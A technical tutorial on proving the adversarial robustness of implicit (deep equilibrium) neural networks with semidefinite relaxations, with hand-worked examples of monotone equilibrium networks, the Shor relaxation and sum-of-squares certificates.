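# Certifying the robustness of implicit neural networks with semidefinite programming

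## Stating what is to be certified: the equilibrium network and the robustness claim

An implicit neural network, also called an equilibrium network or deep equilibrium model (DEQ), is a neural network whose hidden state is the solution of an equation. An ordinary feedforward network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector from the previous one. An implicit network instead has a single hidden vector z, which solves an equation determined by the weights and the input. A numerical solver finds z, a linear map turns it into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

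Classifiers of either kind can have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the prediction. Testing many alterations may find one, but it cannot prove that none exists, because the possible alterations form a continuum. Certification is an attempt to prove mathematically that the prediction stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Semidefinite programming, a branch of convex optimisation, can supply such proofs for implicit networks. Before optimising, one must check that the network computes a well-defined function and then state exactly what the proof should establish about it.

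### The implicit layer

Let the input x hold p0 numbers (the pixel values of an image, say), let the hidden state z hold p numbers, and let there be K classes. The network is

z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + u)

F(x) = Cz + c

where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces every negative entry of a vector with zero. Training sets the matrices W, U and C and the vectors u and c, and F(x) lists the K scores. The odd thing is that z stands on both sides of the first line. A vector z that solves it is an equilibrium, or fixed point: put it in on the right and the same z comes out on the left.

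Feedforward networks are a special case. In *Implicit Deep Learning*, El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues (2019) stack all the hidden layers of such a network into one long vector z. W then has nonzero blocks only above its diagonal, and solving the equation block by block is an ordinary forward pass. If W also has nonzero blocks on or below its diagonal, units can feed back into one another, which a feedforward network does not allow.

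Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, arrived at the same kind of layer from very deep sequence models that reuse one set of weights at every layer. They observed that the hidden state tends to settle as the depth grows, and proposed solving directly for the point where it settles, so that training need not store the intermediate layers. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, introduced the monotone operator equilibrium network (monDEQ), whose equilibrium is unique by default, unlike in either earlier line of work. The first robustness certificates for monDEQs followed in 2021: a closed-form Lipschitz bound by Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter, and then the three semidefinite programs of Chen, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*. El Ghaoui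 and colleagues had already bounded how far the hidden state of an implicit network can move, in one variant with a semidefinite program. Implicit models are now used in image reconstruction, scientific computing and language-model reasoning, according to Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Power of Implicit Models*, and *DEFlow* (2026) uses one for reinforcement learning. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) still counts the existence of a solution among the key challenges, and *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) attempts to guarantee convergence for a larger family of deep equilibrium models.

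### No equilibrium, one, or several

With a single hidden unit, the equation is z = max(0, az + b), where b is the input's contribution. When a = 2 and b = −1, both z = 0 and z = 1 are solutions. When a = 2 and b = 1, there is no solution, because z = 0 makes the right side 1, and a positive z would have to satisfy z = 2z + 1, which gives z = −1, a contradiction. So the same network has two candidate states for some inputs and none for others. When a is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution for every b, namely max(0, b)/(1 − a).

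Certification needs the equilibrium to be unique. If an input has two equilibria, two solvers (or one solver from two starting points) could return different classes, and there would be no well-defined function F to certify.

For networks with many units, El Ghaoui and colleagues show that there is exactly one equilibrium if the largest eigenvalue of |W|, the matrix of absolute values of W's entries, is below 1. Iterating the equation from zero then converges to that equilibrium. They point out that the test is conservative. In the scalar case, a = −4 still gives a unique equilibrium but fails the test because |a| = 4 is not below 1.

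### How a monDEQ guarantees exactly one

Winston and Kolter use a condition that takes account of signs. For some number m above 0, the monotonicity parameter, they require

I − W ⪰ mI

which is shorthand for a statement about the symmetric part: I − (W + Wᵀ)/2 has no eigenvalue below m. Equivalently, dᵀ(I − W)d ≥ m‖d‖² for every vector d. With one unit this says 1 − a ≥ m, so some positive m exists precisely when a is below 1.

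A short argument shows why the condition suffices. Consider a damped version of the iteration,

z ← ReLU((1 − α)z + α(Wz + Ux + u))

with a step size α above 0. Its fixed points are exactly the equilibria of the network, whatever α is. (Write r = z − Wz − Ux − u. In both cases the fixed points are the z in which each unit has either z positive and r zero, or z zero and r non-negative.) Now run one update from two different states and let d be the difference between them. Just before the ReLU the difference is d − α(I − W)d, and its squared length is at most (1 − 2αm + α²L²)‖d‖², where L is the largest factor by which I − W stretches a vector. The ReLU cannot push two points further apart. If α is below 2m/L², the factor in brackets is below 1, every update draws any two states together by at least a fixed ratio, and the contraction mapping theorem leaves exactly one state that does not move.

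This damped iteration, known as forward-backward splitting, is also a practical solver. However, Winston and Kolter found that it failed to converge for α above 0.125 on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes. They prefer Peaceman-Rachford splitting, which converges for every positive α but requires inverting the matrix I + α(I − W) once for each W.

Training tends to push W out of the permitted region. The remedy is to train two unrestricted p × p matrices A and B and to build W from them:

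W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

The part B − Bᵀ is antisymmetric, so the symmetric part of I − W is mI + AᵀA. Since AᵀA has no negative eigenvalue, the condition holds automatically. Conversely, every W that satisfies the condition can be written in this form, because (1 − m)I − (W + Wᵀ)/2 then has no negative eigenvalue and factors as AᵀA, while B = W/2 gives the antisymmetric part. The designer chooses m before training. A larger m makes the hidden state less sensitive to the input, because m is the denominator of the closed-form Lipschitz bound, but it also restricts W more.

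The condition excludes some well-behaved networks. With W = [[0, 10], [0, 0]], the second unit feeds the first but not the reverse, so the equilibrium is always unique, yet the symmetric part of I − W has the eigenvalue −4. Liu and colleagues object more broadly to every construction that bounds the sensitivity of the equilibrium uniformly over all inputs. They accept that such a bound improves robustness, but argue that it prevents the network from representing maps that are steep in places, where they think implicit models have an advantage. Winston and Kolter's training results, however, favor the condition. Their multi-tier convolutional monDEQ with 170,000 parameters reached 72% on CIFAR-10, and a version with a million parameters and augmented training data reached 89%. Standard DEQs with the same structure as the smaller model diverged within the first few epochs. So did versions that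 had the monotone W but used a generic root-finder (Broyden's method), which suggests that the matching solver matters as much as the weights.

### A network with two hidden units

Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, use an example small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden units and no bias terms:

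W = 0.1 [[5, −1], [1, 5]], U = 0.1 [[1, 1], [−1, 1]]

The output is z1 − z2, and the network predicts class 1 if it is positive and class 0 otherwise. The symmetric part of I − W is 0.5 times the identity, so this is a monDEQ with m = 0.5. In the parametrisation above, A is zero and the only nonzero entry of B is −0.1, in the upper right corner.

For the input x = (0.2, 0.5), Ux is (0.07, 0.03). Starting from z = (0, 0), the iteration gives (0.07, 0.03), then (0.102, 0.052), then roughly (0.116, 0.066), and goes on towards (0.1231, 0.0846). One can also get there in a single step. Suppose both units are positive at the equilibrium, so that the ReLU does nothing. Then (I − W)z = Ux, or

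0.5 z1 + 0.1 z2 = 0.07

−0.1 z1 + 0.5 z2 = 0.03

with the solution z1 = 0.032/0.26 ≈ 0.1231 and z2 = 0.022/0.26 ≈ 0.0846. Both are positive, as supposed, and by uniqueness there is no other equilibrium to look for. The output is 0.0385 and the prediction is class 1.

Müller and colleagues present this W as one damped solver step, with α = 0.1, for a monDEQ with weights [[−4, −1], [1, −4]] and input matrix [[1, 1], [−1, 1]], built with m = 4. The two networks have identical equilibria. Without damping, iterating the monDEQ from (0, 0) alternates forever between (0, 0) and (0.7, 0.3), even though its equilibrium exists and is unique. A certificate should therefore be about the equilibrium, not any particular way of computing it, and Müller and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both certify the equilibrium. A solver with a convergence guarantee can compute it to any desired accuracy.

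### The claim to prove

Let x0 be an input and y its predicted class. The perturbation region is a ball around x0 whose shape and size depend on the norm, so a radius means little unless the norm is stated. The L2 ball of radius ε contains every x within Euclidean distance ε of x0, so the squared pixel changes sum to at most ε². In the L-infinity ball, each pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others. For the same ε, the L-infinity ball is much larger in high dimension. Its corners lie at Euclidean distance ε√p0 from the centre, which is 28ε for an image from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, where p0 = 784 pixels.

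For each class i other than the predicted class y, the score gap at x is F(x)_i − F(x)_y. The network is ε-robust at x0 if every gap is negative for every x in the ball. To check robustness, we therefore maximise each of the K − 1 gaps over the ball and see whether every maximum is below zero.

We can do this exactly for the two-unit network. If z1 is the score of class 1 and z2 is the score of class 0, the only gap is z2 − z1, which is −0.0385 at x0. As long as both units stay positive, solving the linear system for a general x gives z1 − z2 = (5x1 − x2)/13. The worst point of an L-infinity ball of radius ε around x0 lowers x1 by ε and raises x2 by ε, which reduces z1 − z2 to (0.5 − 6ε)/13. This is positive up to ε = 1/12, about 0.083, and both units stay positive up to that radius. The same calculation for the L2 ball replaces 6 with √26 and gives a radius of about 0.098.

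This worked because one linear formula covered the whole ball. But each unit can be either zero or positive, so p units allow up to 2^p combinations, each with its own formula, and 87 units allow too many to check. Practical verifiers instead compute an upper bound on each gap, because if the bound is negative, the gap must be negative too.

A certificate is a proof that no input within radius ε changes the prediction. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it certifies every true one. A verifier based on upper bounds is sound but usually incomplete. For example, one bound from El Ghaoui and colleagues limits the change in the scores, entry by entry, to |C|(I − |W|)⁻¹|U| times the change in the input, where the bars denote entrywise absolute values. For the output z1 − z2 of the two-unit network and an L-infinity ball, this limit is exactly ε. The output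 starts at 0.0385, so the bound certifies every radius below 0.0385 but fails to certify radii between there and 0.083, where the network is also robust. It misses them because taking absolute values discards the cancellation between the two units. Semidefinite programs keep more of this kind of information, which is a good part of the case for using them.

Two percentages summarise the results on a test set. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at radius ε. Attack accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and on which a given attack fails. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the classification error and moves it back into the ball if it leaves. A successful attack is a counterexample to robustness, so a sound verifier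 cannot certify that input, and certified accuracy cannot exceed attack accuracy. Suppose that a network classifies 97 out of 100 images correctly, PGD succeeds on 20 of those, and a verifier certifies 60. The network is then robust on between 60 and 77 images, with 17 undecided. A stronger attack or a tighter bound could reduce the undecided number, but one cannot tell from the two percentages alone how much of it is due to a weak attack and how much to a loose bound.

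### Why a loop defeats layer-by-layer verifiers

Most verifiers for feedforward networks start with the ball and compute a region that is sure to contain every possible output of the first layer. They pass that region through the second layer and continue to the end, where they check that the predicted class has the highest score everywhere in the final region. Chen and colleagues review many such tools, along with others built for ordinary networks, and find none that applies directly to DEQs.

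The obstacle is the loop. A solver repeats its update until z stops changing, the number of repetitions depends on the input, and nothing caps it in advance. One could unroll a fixed number of updates and treat them as layers, but the result would be a statement about an unfinished iterate, and every extra update adds its own slack to the region. Program analysis has a general remedy for unbounded loops, called Kleene iteration: merge the regions from successive passes until the merged region no longer grows. The result is sound. It also covers all the intermediate states on the way to the equilibrium, which have no bearing on the prediction. Müller and colleagues try this on the two-unit network with an L-infinity radius of 0.05. The output interval they obtain contains zero, so there is no certificate, although the true output never falls below 0.0154 on that ball. (Their own verifier,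 CRAFT, gets round the merging.)

The alternative is to leave out the loop. The equation z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + u) fully describes the equilibrium without reference to iterations, and an optimisation problem can use it as a constraint. However, the ReLU makes the problem non-convex, so it can be solved exactly only for small networks. A semidefinite program provides a convex relaxation of this problem.

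### Semidefinite programs, and what a single layer buys

A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite (PSD) if it has no negative eigenvalue, or equivalently if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Take

M = [[1, t], [t, 4]]

for which vᵀMv = v1² + 2t·v1v2 + 4v2². At t = 2 this is the square (v1 + 2v2)², so M is PSD. At t = 3 the vector v = (3, −1) gives 9 − 18 + 4 = −5, so M is not. In general this M is PSD exactly when t² ≤ 4.

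A semidefinite program (SDP) optimises a linear objective over PSD matrices whose entries obey linear constraints. "Maximise t such that M is PSD" is a small example, with optimal value 2. With v = (2, −1), vᵀMv equals 8 − 4t, which cannot be negative when M is PSD, so t cannot exceed 2. Upper bounds for larger SDPs can be proved in the same way, which makes SDPs useful for certification. A solver can search for multipliers that prove a score gap stays below some value, and anyone can then check those multipliers without repeating the search.

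The PSD matrix in such a semidefinite program has roughly one row for every input and every hidden unit, and the computation needed to solve the program increases quickly as the matrix grows. For the related task of bounding a deep network's Lipschitz constant accurately, Chen and colleagues report that earlier successes were limited to networks with at most two hidden layers and fewer than a hundred nodes. They consider DEQs a more promising target because they have only one implicit layer, so p0 + p variables describe the whole network however many iterations its solver takes.

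A monDEQ reduces the number of variables only if it needs fewer hidden units than a deep network, since a feedforward network is itself an implicit network with all its layers stacked into z. On easy data it may not need fewer. El Ghaoui and colleagues trained an implicit model with 100 hidden units on MNIST and got 97.6% accuracy, against 97.2% for a feedforward network with hidden layers of 60 and 40 units. Still, good accuracy on MNIST takes few enough units for an SDP to handle. The fully connected monDEQ of Winston and Kolter reached 98.1% with 84,000 parameters, and the network that Chen and colleagues set out to certify has 87 hidden units, which together with the 784 pixels makes 871 variables.

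## Turning the equilibrium equation into a semidefinite program

A semidefinite program allows only linear constraints on the entries of a PSD matrix, but the ReLU in the equilibrium equation is not linear. The translation first rewrites the ReLU exactly as polynomial conditions of degree at most two. It then relaxes those conditions into linear ones, which can make a bound loose.

### The ReLU as three polynomial conditions

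For two numbers x and y, y = ReLU(x) holds exactly when

y(y − x) = 0, y ≥ x, y ≥ 0

The equation allows only y = 0 or y = x, and the inequalities rule out the smaller value. For example, y ≥ x excludes 0 when x = 3, and y ≥ 0 excludes −2 when x = −2.

Chen and colleagues apply this to every hidden unit of the implicit layer. Write q = Wz + Ux + u for the vector that enters the ReLU. The equilibrium equation is then equivalent to

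z_j(z_j − q_j) = 0, z_j ≥ q_j, z_j ≥ 0, for j = 1, …, p

The loop causes no trouble here: q contains z, but z_j·q_j is still a polynomial of degree two. The network with 87 hidden units gives 87 quadratic equations and 174 linear inequalities. (The slope of the ReLU has a similar description, which the Lipschitz Model needs.)

The perturbation ball also has to become polynomial. The L2 ball takes one inequality and the L-infinity ball takes p0, one for each pixel:

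L2: ε² − ‖x − x0‖² ≥ 0

L-infinity: ε² − (x_i − x0_i)² ≥ 0, for i = 1, …, p0

Each score gap is a linear function of z, so certification now means maximising a linear function under linear and quadratic constraints. The problem is still exact, but it remains non-convex because each equation z_j(z_j − q_j) = 0 requires z_j to be either 0 or q_j.

### The Shor relaxation, step by step

Take the two-unit network from the previous section, with variables x1, x2, z1 and z2. The quadratic condition for its first unit, multiplied by 10, is

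5z1² + z1z2 − x1z1 − x2z1 = 0

The first step is to list the pairwise products of the variables. Four variables have ten such products, including squares, and every constraint is linear in these products and the variables.

The second step gives each product its own variable. Z11 stands for z1², Z12 for z1z2, Y11 for x1z1, and Y21 for x2z1. The condition becomes the linear equation 5Z11 + Z12 − Y11 − Y21 = 0. Replacing x1² with X11 turns the L-infinity constraint on the first pixel, whose central value is 0.2, into X11 − 0.4x1 + 0.04 ≤ ε².

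The new variables need some link to the old ones, or the constraints would mean very little. Arrange everything in one symmetric matrix, the moment matrix, with rows and columns indexed by 1, x and z:

M = [[1, xᵀ, zᵀ], [x, X, Y], [z, Yᵀ, Z]]

If the entries of X, Y and Z are the products they represent, M equals vvᵀ for the column v = (1, x, z), so it is PSD and has rank one. Conversely, every rank-one PSD matrix with a 1 in its top-left corner has this form. The original problem is therefore equivalent to the linear constraints together with the requirement that M be PSD and have rank one.

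The third step is to drop the rank condition, the only remaining source of non-convexity, which leaves a semidefinite program called the Shor relaxation. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, built such a relaxation for feedforward ReLU networks and obtained meaningful guarantees on three networks that had not been trained with it in mind. The relaxation for implicit networks follows theirs. The matrix M is 5 × 5 for the two-unit network, but with 784 pixels and 87 hidden units it has 872 rows and 380,628 distinct entries.

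The bound is sound because dropping a condition can only enlarge the set of candidates. For any input x in the ball and its equilibrium z, the matrix vvᵀ satisfies all the constraints, and its objective value is the true score gap. The maximum over all permitted matrices is therefore at least the true maximum. A positive bound is inconclusive, because the matrix that attains it may not correspond to any input.

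Every PSD matrix with a 1 in its corner, including a spurious one, lists the average products of the entries of some random vector (1, x, z), which is why it is called a "moment matrix". The relaxed constraints therefore only require z_j(z_j − q_j) to be zero on average, whereas in the network it is always zero. When the matrix has rank one, the vector has no randomness.

### One implicit neuron by hand

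A single hidden unit that feeds back into itself satisfies z = ReLU(wz + x), where x is within ε of x0. Let a = 1 − w and assume a > 0, which makes the equilibrium unique. The equation is equivalent to three conditions, z(az − x) = 0, az ≥ x and z ≥ 0. Substituting t = az turns them into t(t − x) = 0, t ≥ x and t ≥ 0, so t = ReLU(x). So z = ReLU(x)/a, and with one unit the loop only rescales the output by 1/a.

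The moment matrix has rows for 1, x and t. Let X, Y and T stand for x², xt and t². The ReLU equation becomes T = Y, and the interval constraint becomes X ≤ ε² − x0² + 2x0x.

How large can t be for a given x? Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, uses a geometric picture that answers this without algebra. A 3 × 3 PSD matrix is a table of inner products of three vectors e, f and g in ordinary space. Here e has length 1, x and t are the heights of f and g along e, and X is the squared length of f. The condition T = Y says that g is perpendicular to g − f, which puts g on the sphere that has f as a diameter. The centre of that sphere is at height x/2 and its radius is √X/2, so the height of g is at most (x + √X)/2. Inserting the largest permitted X gives

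2az ≤ x + √(ε² − x0² + 2x0x)

For x0 = 1 and ε = 2, x ranges from −1 to 3. At x = 0, the relaxation allows az up to √3/2 ≈ 0.866, but the true value is 0. The relaxation is exact at both ends of the interval, because the root equals |x| there and (x + |x|)/2 is ReLU(x).

The calculation also shows why the interval should enter as a squared constraint. The linear inequalities x ≥ −1 and x ≤ 3 describe the same inputs but put no limit on X, so the sphere could be arbitrarily large and the relaxation would give no upper bound on z.

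A common linear alternative, the "triangle" relaxation, bounds az from above by the straight line between the two end points of the ReLU's graph. At x = 0 this bound is 0.75, compared with 0.866 for the semidefinite program. The semidefinite bound is a concave curve through the same two end points, so it never falls below the line, and the triangle is the better relaxation for one unit in isolation.

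The semidefinite program gives a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation when a joint constraint limits the inputs of several units. Take two separate units, t1 = ReLU(x1) and t2 = ReLU(x2), with (x1, x2) in the L2 ball of radius 1 around zero. The true maximum of t1 + t2 is √2 ≈ 1.414. The triangle limits t1 + t2 to 1 + (x1 + x2)/2, which reaches 1.707 on the ball because it bounds each unit separately over the whole interval [−1, 1]. The semidefinite limit is (x1 + x2 + √X11 + √X22)/2. The ball constraint forces X11 + X22 ≤ 1, so x1² and x2² cannot both be large, and the maximum falls to √2. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) proves more generally that its semidefinite relaxation is tight for a ReLU layer whose inputs fill an L2 ball centred at zero. The improvement over bound propagation with linear relaxations is at most a factor of √n for n units.

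### The same bound as an identity

Every semidefinite program has a dual, a second program that searches for a proof of the bound. In the one-neuron example with x0 = 1 and ε = 2, the true maximum of t is 3. This line proves it:

3 − t = ¼(x − ⅔t − 1)² + (2/9)(t − 3)² + ¼(4 − (x − 1)²) − ⅓t(t − x)

Multiplying out the right side shows that it equals the left side for all x and t. The first two terms are squares. The third is a positive multiple of the interval constraint, so it is non-negative for every permitted x. The last is a multiple of the ReLU equation, so it is zero at every equilibrium. So 3 − t cannot be negative at any equilibrium with a permitted x.

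The general form is known as Putinar's certificate. Write g_i ≥ 0 for the inequality constraints and h_j = 0 for the equations. To prove that a score gap never exceeds λ, find

λ − gap = σ0 + Σ σ_i g_i + Σ τ_j h_j

where σ0 is a sum of squares of polynomials. At the lowest order, the σ_i are non-negative numbers, the τ_j are numbers of either sign, and σ0 is a sum of squares of linear expressions (constants allowed). A quadratic polynomial is such a sum exactly when it equals vᵀGv for a PSD matrix G, with v = (1, x, z) as before. Chen and colleagues call G a Gram matrix. Looking for the smallest λ is therefore again a semidefinite program, with a matrix of the same 872 rows. But λ and the multipliers determine G completely, so the unknowns are few: besides λ, there are 262 multipliers for the L2 ball and 1,045 for the L-infinity ball.

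For a monDEQ, such a certificate always exists for some finite λ. Give every ReLU equation the multiplier −1 and the L2 constraint a multiplier s. The quadratic part of σ0 is then

zᵀ(I − W)z − zᵀUx + s‖x‖²

By monotonicity, the first term is at least m‖z‖². The whole expression is therefore positive for all nonzero (x, z) once s exceeds ‖U‖²/(4m), where ‖U‖ is the largest factor by which U stretches a vector. A large enough λ then compensates for the linear and constant terms. For the L-infinity ball, the same argument works with all p0 constraints given the multiplier s. The program therefore cannot return infinity, though the resulting bound may be far too weak to certify anything.

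The moment program and its dual need not have equal optimal values. They do if one of them is bounded and strictly feasible, meaning that it has a solution with a positive definite matrix and some slack in every inequality. The same construction makes the dual strictly feasible if the linear constraints also get small positive multipliers. Numerical solvers behave better if the moment program is strictly feasible too. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) finds that relaxations of deep feedforward networks are likely to lose strict feasibility as depth grows, and that the lower and upper bounds verifiers usually add for each unit can worsen the problem. Neither unequal optimal values nor a loss of strict feasibility affects soundness, because any valid identity proves its λ, even if that λ is not optimal.

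### Higher orders, and what they cost

Allowing more general multipliers makes the certificate stronger. In the order-d certificate, the σ_i are sums of squares of polynomials and the τ_j are arbitrary polynomials, with every product on the right side of degree at most 2d. The resulting semidefinite programs form the Lasserre hierarchy, whose first member is the Shor relaxation when the constraints are quadratic. Increasing d never loosens the bound, and the bounds converge to the true maximum under the Archimedean condition, which requires a certificate of the same form proving that the variables stay within some ball. A monDEQ satisfies this condition because the multipliers constructed above provide such a certificate.

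At order d, the moment matrix has a row for every product of at most d variables. With n = p0 + p variables, that makes n + 1 rows at order 1 and (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 at order 2. For 784 pixels and 87 hidden units, there are 872 rows at order 1 and 380,628 at order 2. The order-2 matrix would take up more than a terabyte in double precision and contain about 24 billion distinct unknowns. Chen and colleagues report that Mosek, the solver they use, can handle PSD matrices with fewer than about 5,000 rows. An order-2 program stays below that limit only with 98 variables or fewer, which is too few for even a 10 × 10 image. They therefore use order 1 for all three of their models.

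There is a cheaper way to tighten the bound, which is to add quadratic inequalities that every true equilibrium satisfies but a spurious moment matrix may violate. One family comes from DeepSDP, a verifier for feedforward networks by Fazlyab and colleagues, and uses the fact that the ReLU never has a slope below 0 or above 1. For any two units i and j,

(z_i − z_j)(z_i − z_j − (q_i − q_j)) ≤ 0

This also holds for an equilibrium layer, because it depends only on the ReLU and not on where q comes from. For 87 units there are 3,741 pairs, but the matrix stays the same size.

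### When the order-1 bound is exact

DeepSDP is the dual of a Shor relaxation like the one above, for feedforward networks. When does it give the true maximum? Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, state conditions for networks with a single hidden layer. A relaxation is tight if its optimal value equals that of the original problem, which happens exactly when some optimal matrix has rank one. (Zhang asks for more, namely that the rank-one solution be the only one, because interior-point solvers otherwise return a matrix of higher rank.)

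Their first theorem concerns one neuron whose input ranges over an interval, and proves tightness if the centre of the interval plus the bias is non-negative. The curve from the hand calculation explains the condition. When x0 ≥ 0, the limit (x + √(ε² − x0² + 2x0x))/2 increases all the way to the right end, where it is exact. When x0 is negative, it can peak earlier. On the interval from −2.5 to 0.5, where x0 = −1 and ε = 1.5, it peaks at x = 0.125 with the value 0.5625, although ReLU(x) never exceeds 0.5 there. The matrix

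[[1, 0.125, 0.5625], [0.125, 1, 0.5625], [0.5625, 0.5625, 0.5625]]

is PSD, satisfies all the constraints and attains that value.

This matrix is also a counterexample to their second theorem, that the relaxation is always tight when the input set is an L2 ball. In one dimension an L2 ball is an interval, and the interval from −2.5 to 0.5 meets all of the theorem's assumptions. The gap in the proof is probably in a lemma that replaces certain vectors with their projections but doesn't update some coefficients that depend on those vectors. The third theorem covers a box of inputs with the identity as weight matrix. The problem then splits into one problem per neuron, and the centre condition from the first theorem has to hold for each neuron.

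The centre condition fails for every unit that is inactive at x0, and a ReLU network usually has many of those. For one such neuron, with x0 < 0 and a radius ε below |x0|, the true maximum is zero, but the relaxation gives ε²/(4|x0|). Halving the radius cuts this error to a quarter, so inactive units loosen the bound only slightly at small radii.

The one-neuron theorem carries over to an equilibrium layer because the loop only rescales the output. Its extension to several units also carries over if both W and U are diagonal. When W couples the units, the proofs no longer apply. They need the quantity entering each ReLU to be a fixed linear function of the input plus a constant, but the coupling makes it also depend on the other hidden units.

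The counterexample above also rules out a general exactness theorem for monDEQs at order 1, since a single neuron without feedback is a monDEQ with W = 0. Depth is another source of looseness. Zhang studies the reverse problem, finding the smallest perturbation that moves the output close to a target, and proves that the relaxation is exact for one hidden layer under mild conditions but usually loose for several. An implicit layer can contain several ordinary layers. The previous section gave W = [[0, 10], [0, 0]] as a well-behaved network that violates the monotonicity condition. Multiplying the value of its second unit by 100, and adjusting the weights so that the network computes the same function, changes the entry 10 to 0.1. The smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of I − W is then 0.95, so the condition holds. The same kind of rescaling turns any feedforward ReLU network into a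 monDEQ and leaves the order-1 bound unchanged, so the relaxation is as loose on some monDEQs as it is on deep networks.

On the interval from −2.5 to 0.5, order 2 lowers the bound for the single neuron to exactly 0.5, using a 6 × 6 matrix. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026) extend the analysis from single neurons to pairs in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*. They set aside units that stay active or inactive over the whole input box, and assume that each remaining unit shares inputs with at most one other. The shared inputs must affect both units through the same combination, and each unit's private inputs must be able to switch it on or off whatever the values of the shared inputs. Under these assumptions and a further condition on the objective, order 2 is exact and needs only one small matrix for each single unit or pair.

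A fully connected monDEQ on MNIST is far from meeting these assumptions. Each hidden unit generally takes all 784 pixels as input, so no unit has private inputs and the undecided units share all of theirs, even without the connections in W.

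## Certifying one input by bounding its score gaps

Even a loose bound on the score gaps is enough to certify an input if the predicted class scores far enough above the others. The Robustness Model of Chen and colleagues therefore applies the order-1 relaxation directly to each score gap.

Let y be the predicted class at x0, i a rival class, and C_i the row of C that produces the score of class i. The model maximises

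F(x)_i − F(x)_y = (C_i − C_y)z + c_i − c_y

over every x in the ball and its equilibrium z. The Shor relaxation of this problem gives an upper bound δ_i. If δ_i < 0 for every rival class i, the network is ε-robust at x0.

Chen and colleagues' printed formula for the gap leaves out the bias difference c_i − c_y, so it is correct only if the two classes have the same bias. Suppose (C_i − C_y)z has a maximum of −0.2 on the ball and c_i − c_y is 0.3. The printed criterion could then certify the input, although the rival class's score can be 0.1 higher. If the bias difference is negative, leaving it out only makes the test harder to pass. The difference is a constant, so one can add it after solving the program.

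### The procedure

1. Compute the equilibrium at x0 and read off the scores and the predicted class y. When measuring certified accuracy, stop here if y is the wrong class.
2. Write down the relaxed constraints for the hidden units and the ball, with ε in the units of the network's input.
3. Among the rival classes not yet checked, take the one with the highest score at x0. Maximise its gap, including the bias difference.
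4. If the bound is zero or more, stop without a certificate.
5. Otherwise go back to step 3. Once all K − 1 bounds are negative, the input has its certificate.

With ten classes, a certificate takes nine programs, one for each rival class. They share their constraints and differ only in the objective. Starting with the closest rival saves work on inputs that fail, since they often fail on the first program, but an input that passes still needs all nine. The solver can also stop work on a rival class as soon as it has a valid dual identity with λ below zero.

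### An example with two hidden units

Take two inputs and two hidden units without biases, with

W = −I, U = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

The symmetric part of I − W is 2I, so this is a monDEQ with m = 2. Each unit feeds back only into itself, and the loop merely halves its output:

z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)/2, z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)/2

Let x0 = (0, 0) and ε = 1 in the L-infinity norm, so x ranges over the square [−1, 1]². The only rival class has score gap z1 + z2 + c_i − c_y. If both units are active, z1 + z2 equals x1. If only one is active, it equals (x1 + x2)/2 or (x1 − x2)/2. None of these exceeds 1, and the input (1, 0) attains 1, so the true maximum of z1 + z2 is 1.

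For the Shor bound, write a1 = x1 + x2 and a2 = x1 − x2, and let A1 and A2 stand for their squares in the relaxation. The sphere argument for a single neuron gives 4z_j ≤ a_j + √A_j for each unit, and therefore

4(z1 + z2) ≤ 2x1 + √A1 + √A2

Since a1² + a2² = 2(x1² + x2²), the pixel constraints imply A1 + A2 ≤ 4, so √A1 + √A2 is at most 2√2. Because x1 is at most 1, the bound on z1 + z2 is (1 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.207.

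The relaxation attains this value. Let x1 = 1, let x2 be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and set

z1 = (1 + x2 + √2)/4, z2 = (1 − x2 + √2)/4

Averaging the products of these numbers gives a moment matrix that satisfies every relaxed constraint. For instance, the first unit's ReLU equation is z1(2z1 − x1 − x2) = 0. Its left side is −1/4 when x2 = 1 and +1/4 when x2 = −1, so neither outcome is an equilibrium. The relaxation only requires the left side to be zero on average, and it is, because the two errors cancel.

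Two bounds that take less computation are weaker. The triangle relaxation uses the range of a_j, from −2 to 2, and gives 4z_j ≤ a_j + 2 for each unit, so the sum is at most (2x1 + 4)/4, which reaches 1.5. The norm-product bound multiplies the length of the output weights (√2), the closed-form Lipschitz bound ‖U‖/m on the hidden state (√2/2), and the distance from the centre of the square to a corner (√2), which gives √2 ≈ 1.414.

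| | Maximum of z1 + z2 | Score gap if c_i − c_y = −1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | −0.3 |
| Shor relaxation | 1.207 | −0.093 |
| Norm product | 1.414 | 0.114 |
| Triangle relaxation | 1.5 | 0.2 |

With a bias difference of −1.3, only the semidefinite program certifies the input.

The triangle relaxation gives a weaker bound than the semidefinite program because it treats the two units separately. At x = (1, 0) it allows z1 = z2 = 3/4. For the first unit to average 3/4, a1 would have to be 2 three-quarters of the time and −2 the rest, and a2 would have to do the same for the second unit. Then a1² and a2² would each average 4, for a total of 8. But a1 is 2 or −2 only at two corners of the square, and a2 is zero at both. In the semidefinite program, A1 and A2 are built from the same entries for x1², x2² and x1x2, which keeps their total at 4 or below.

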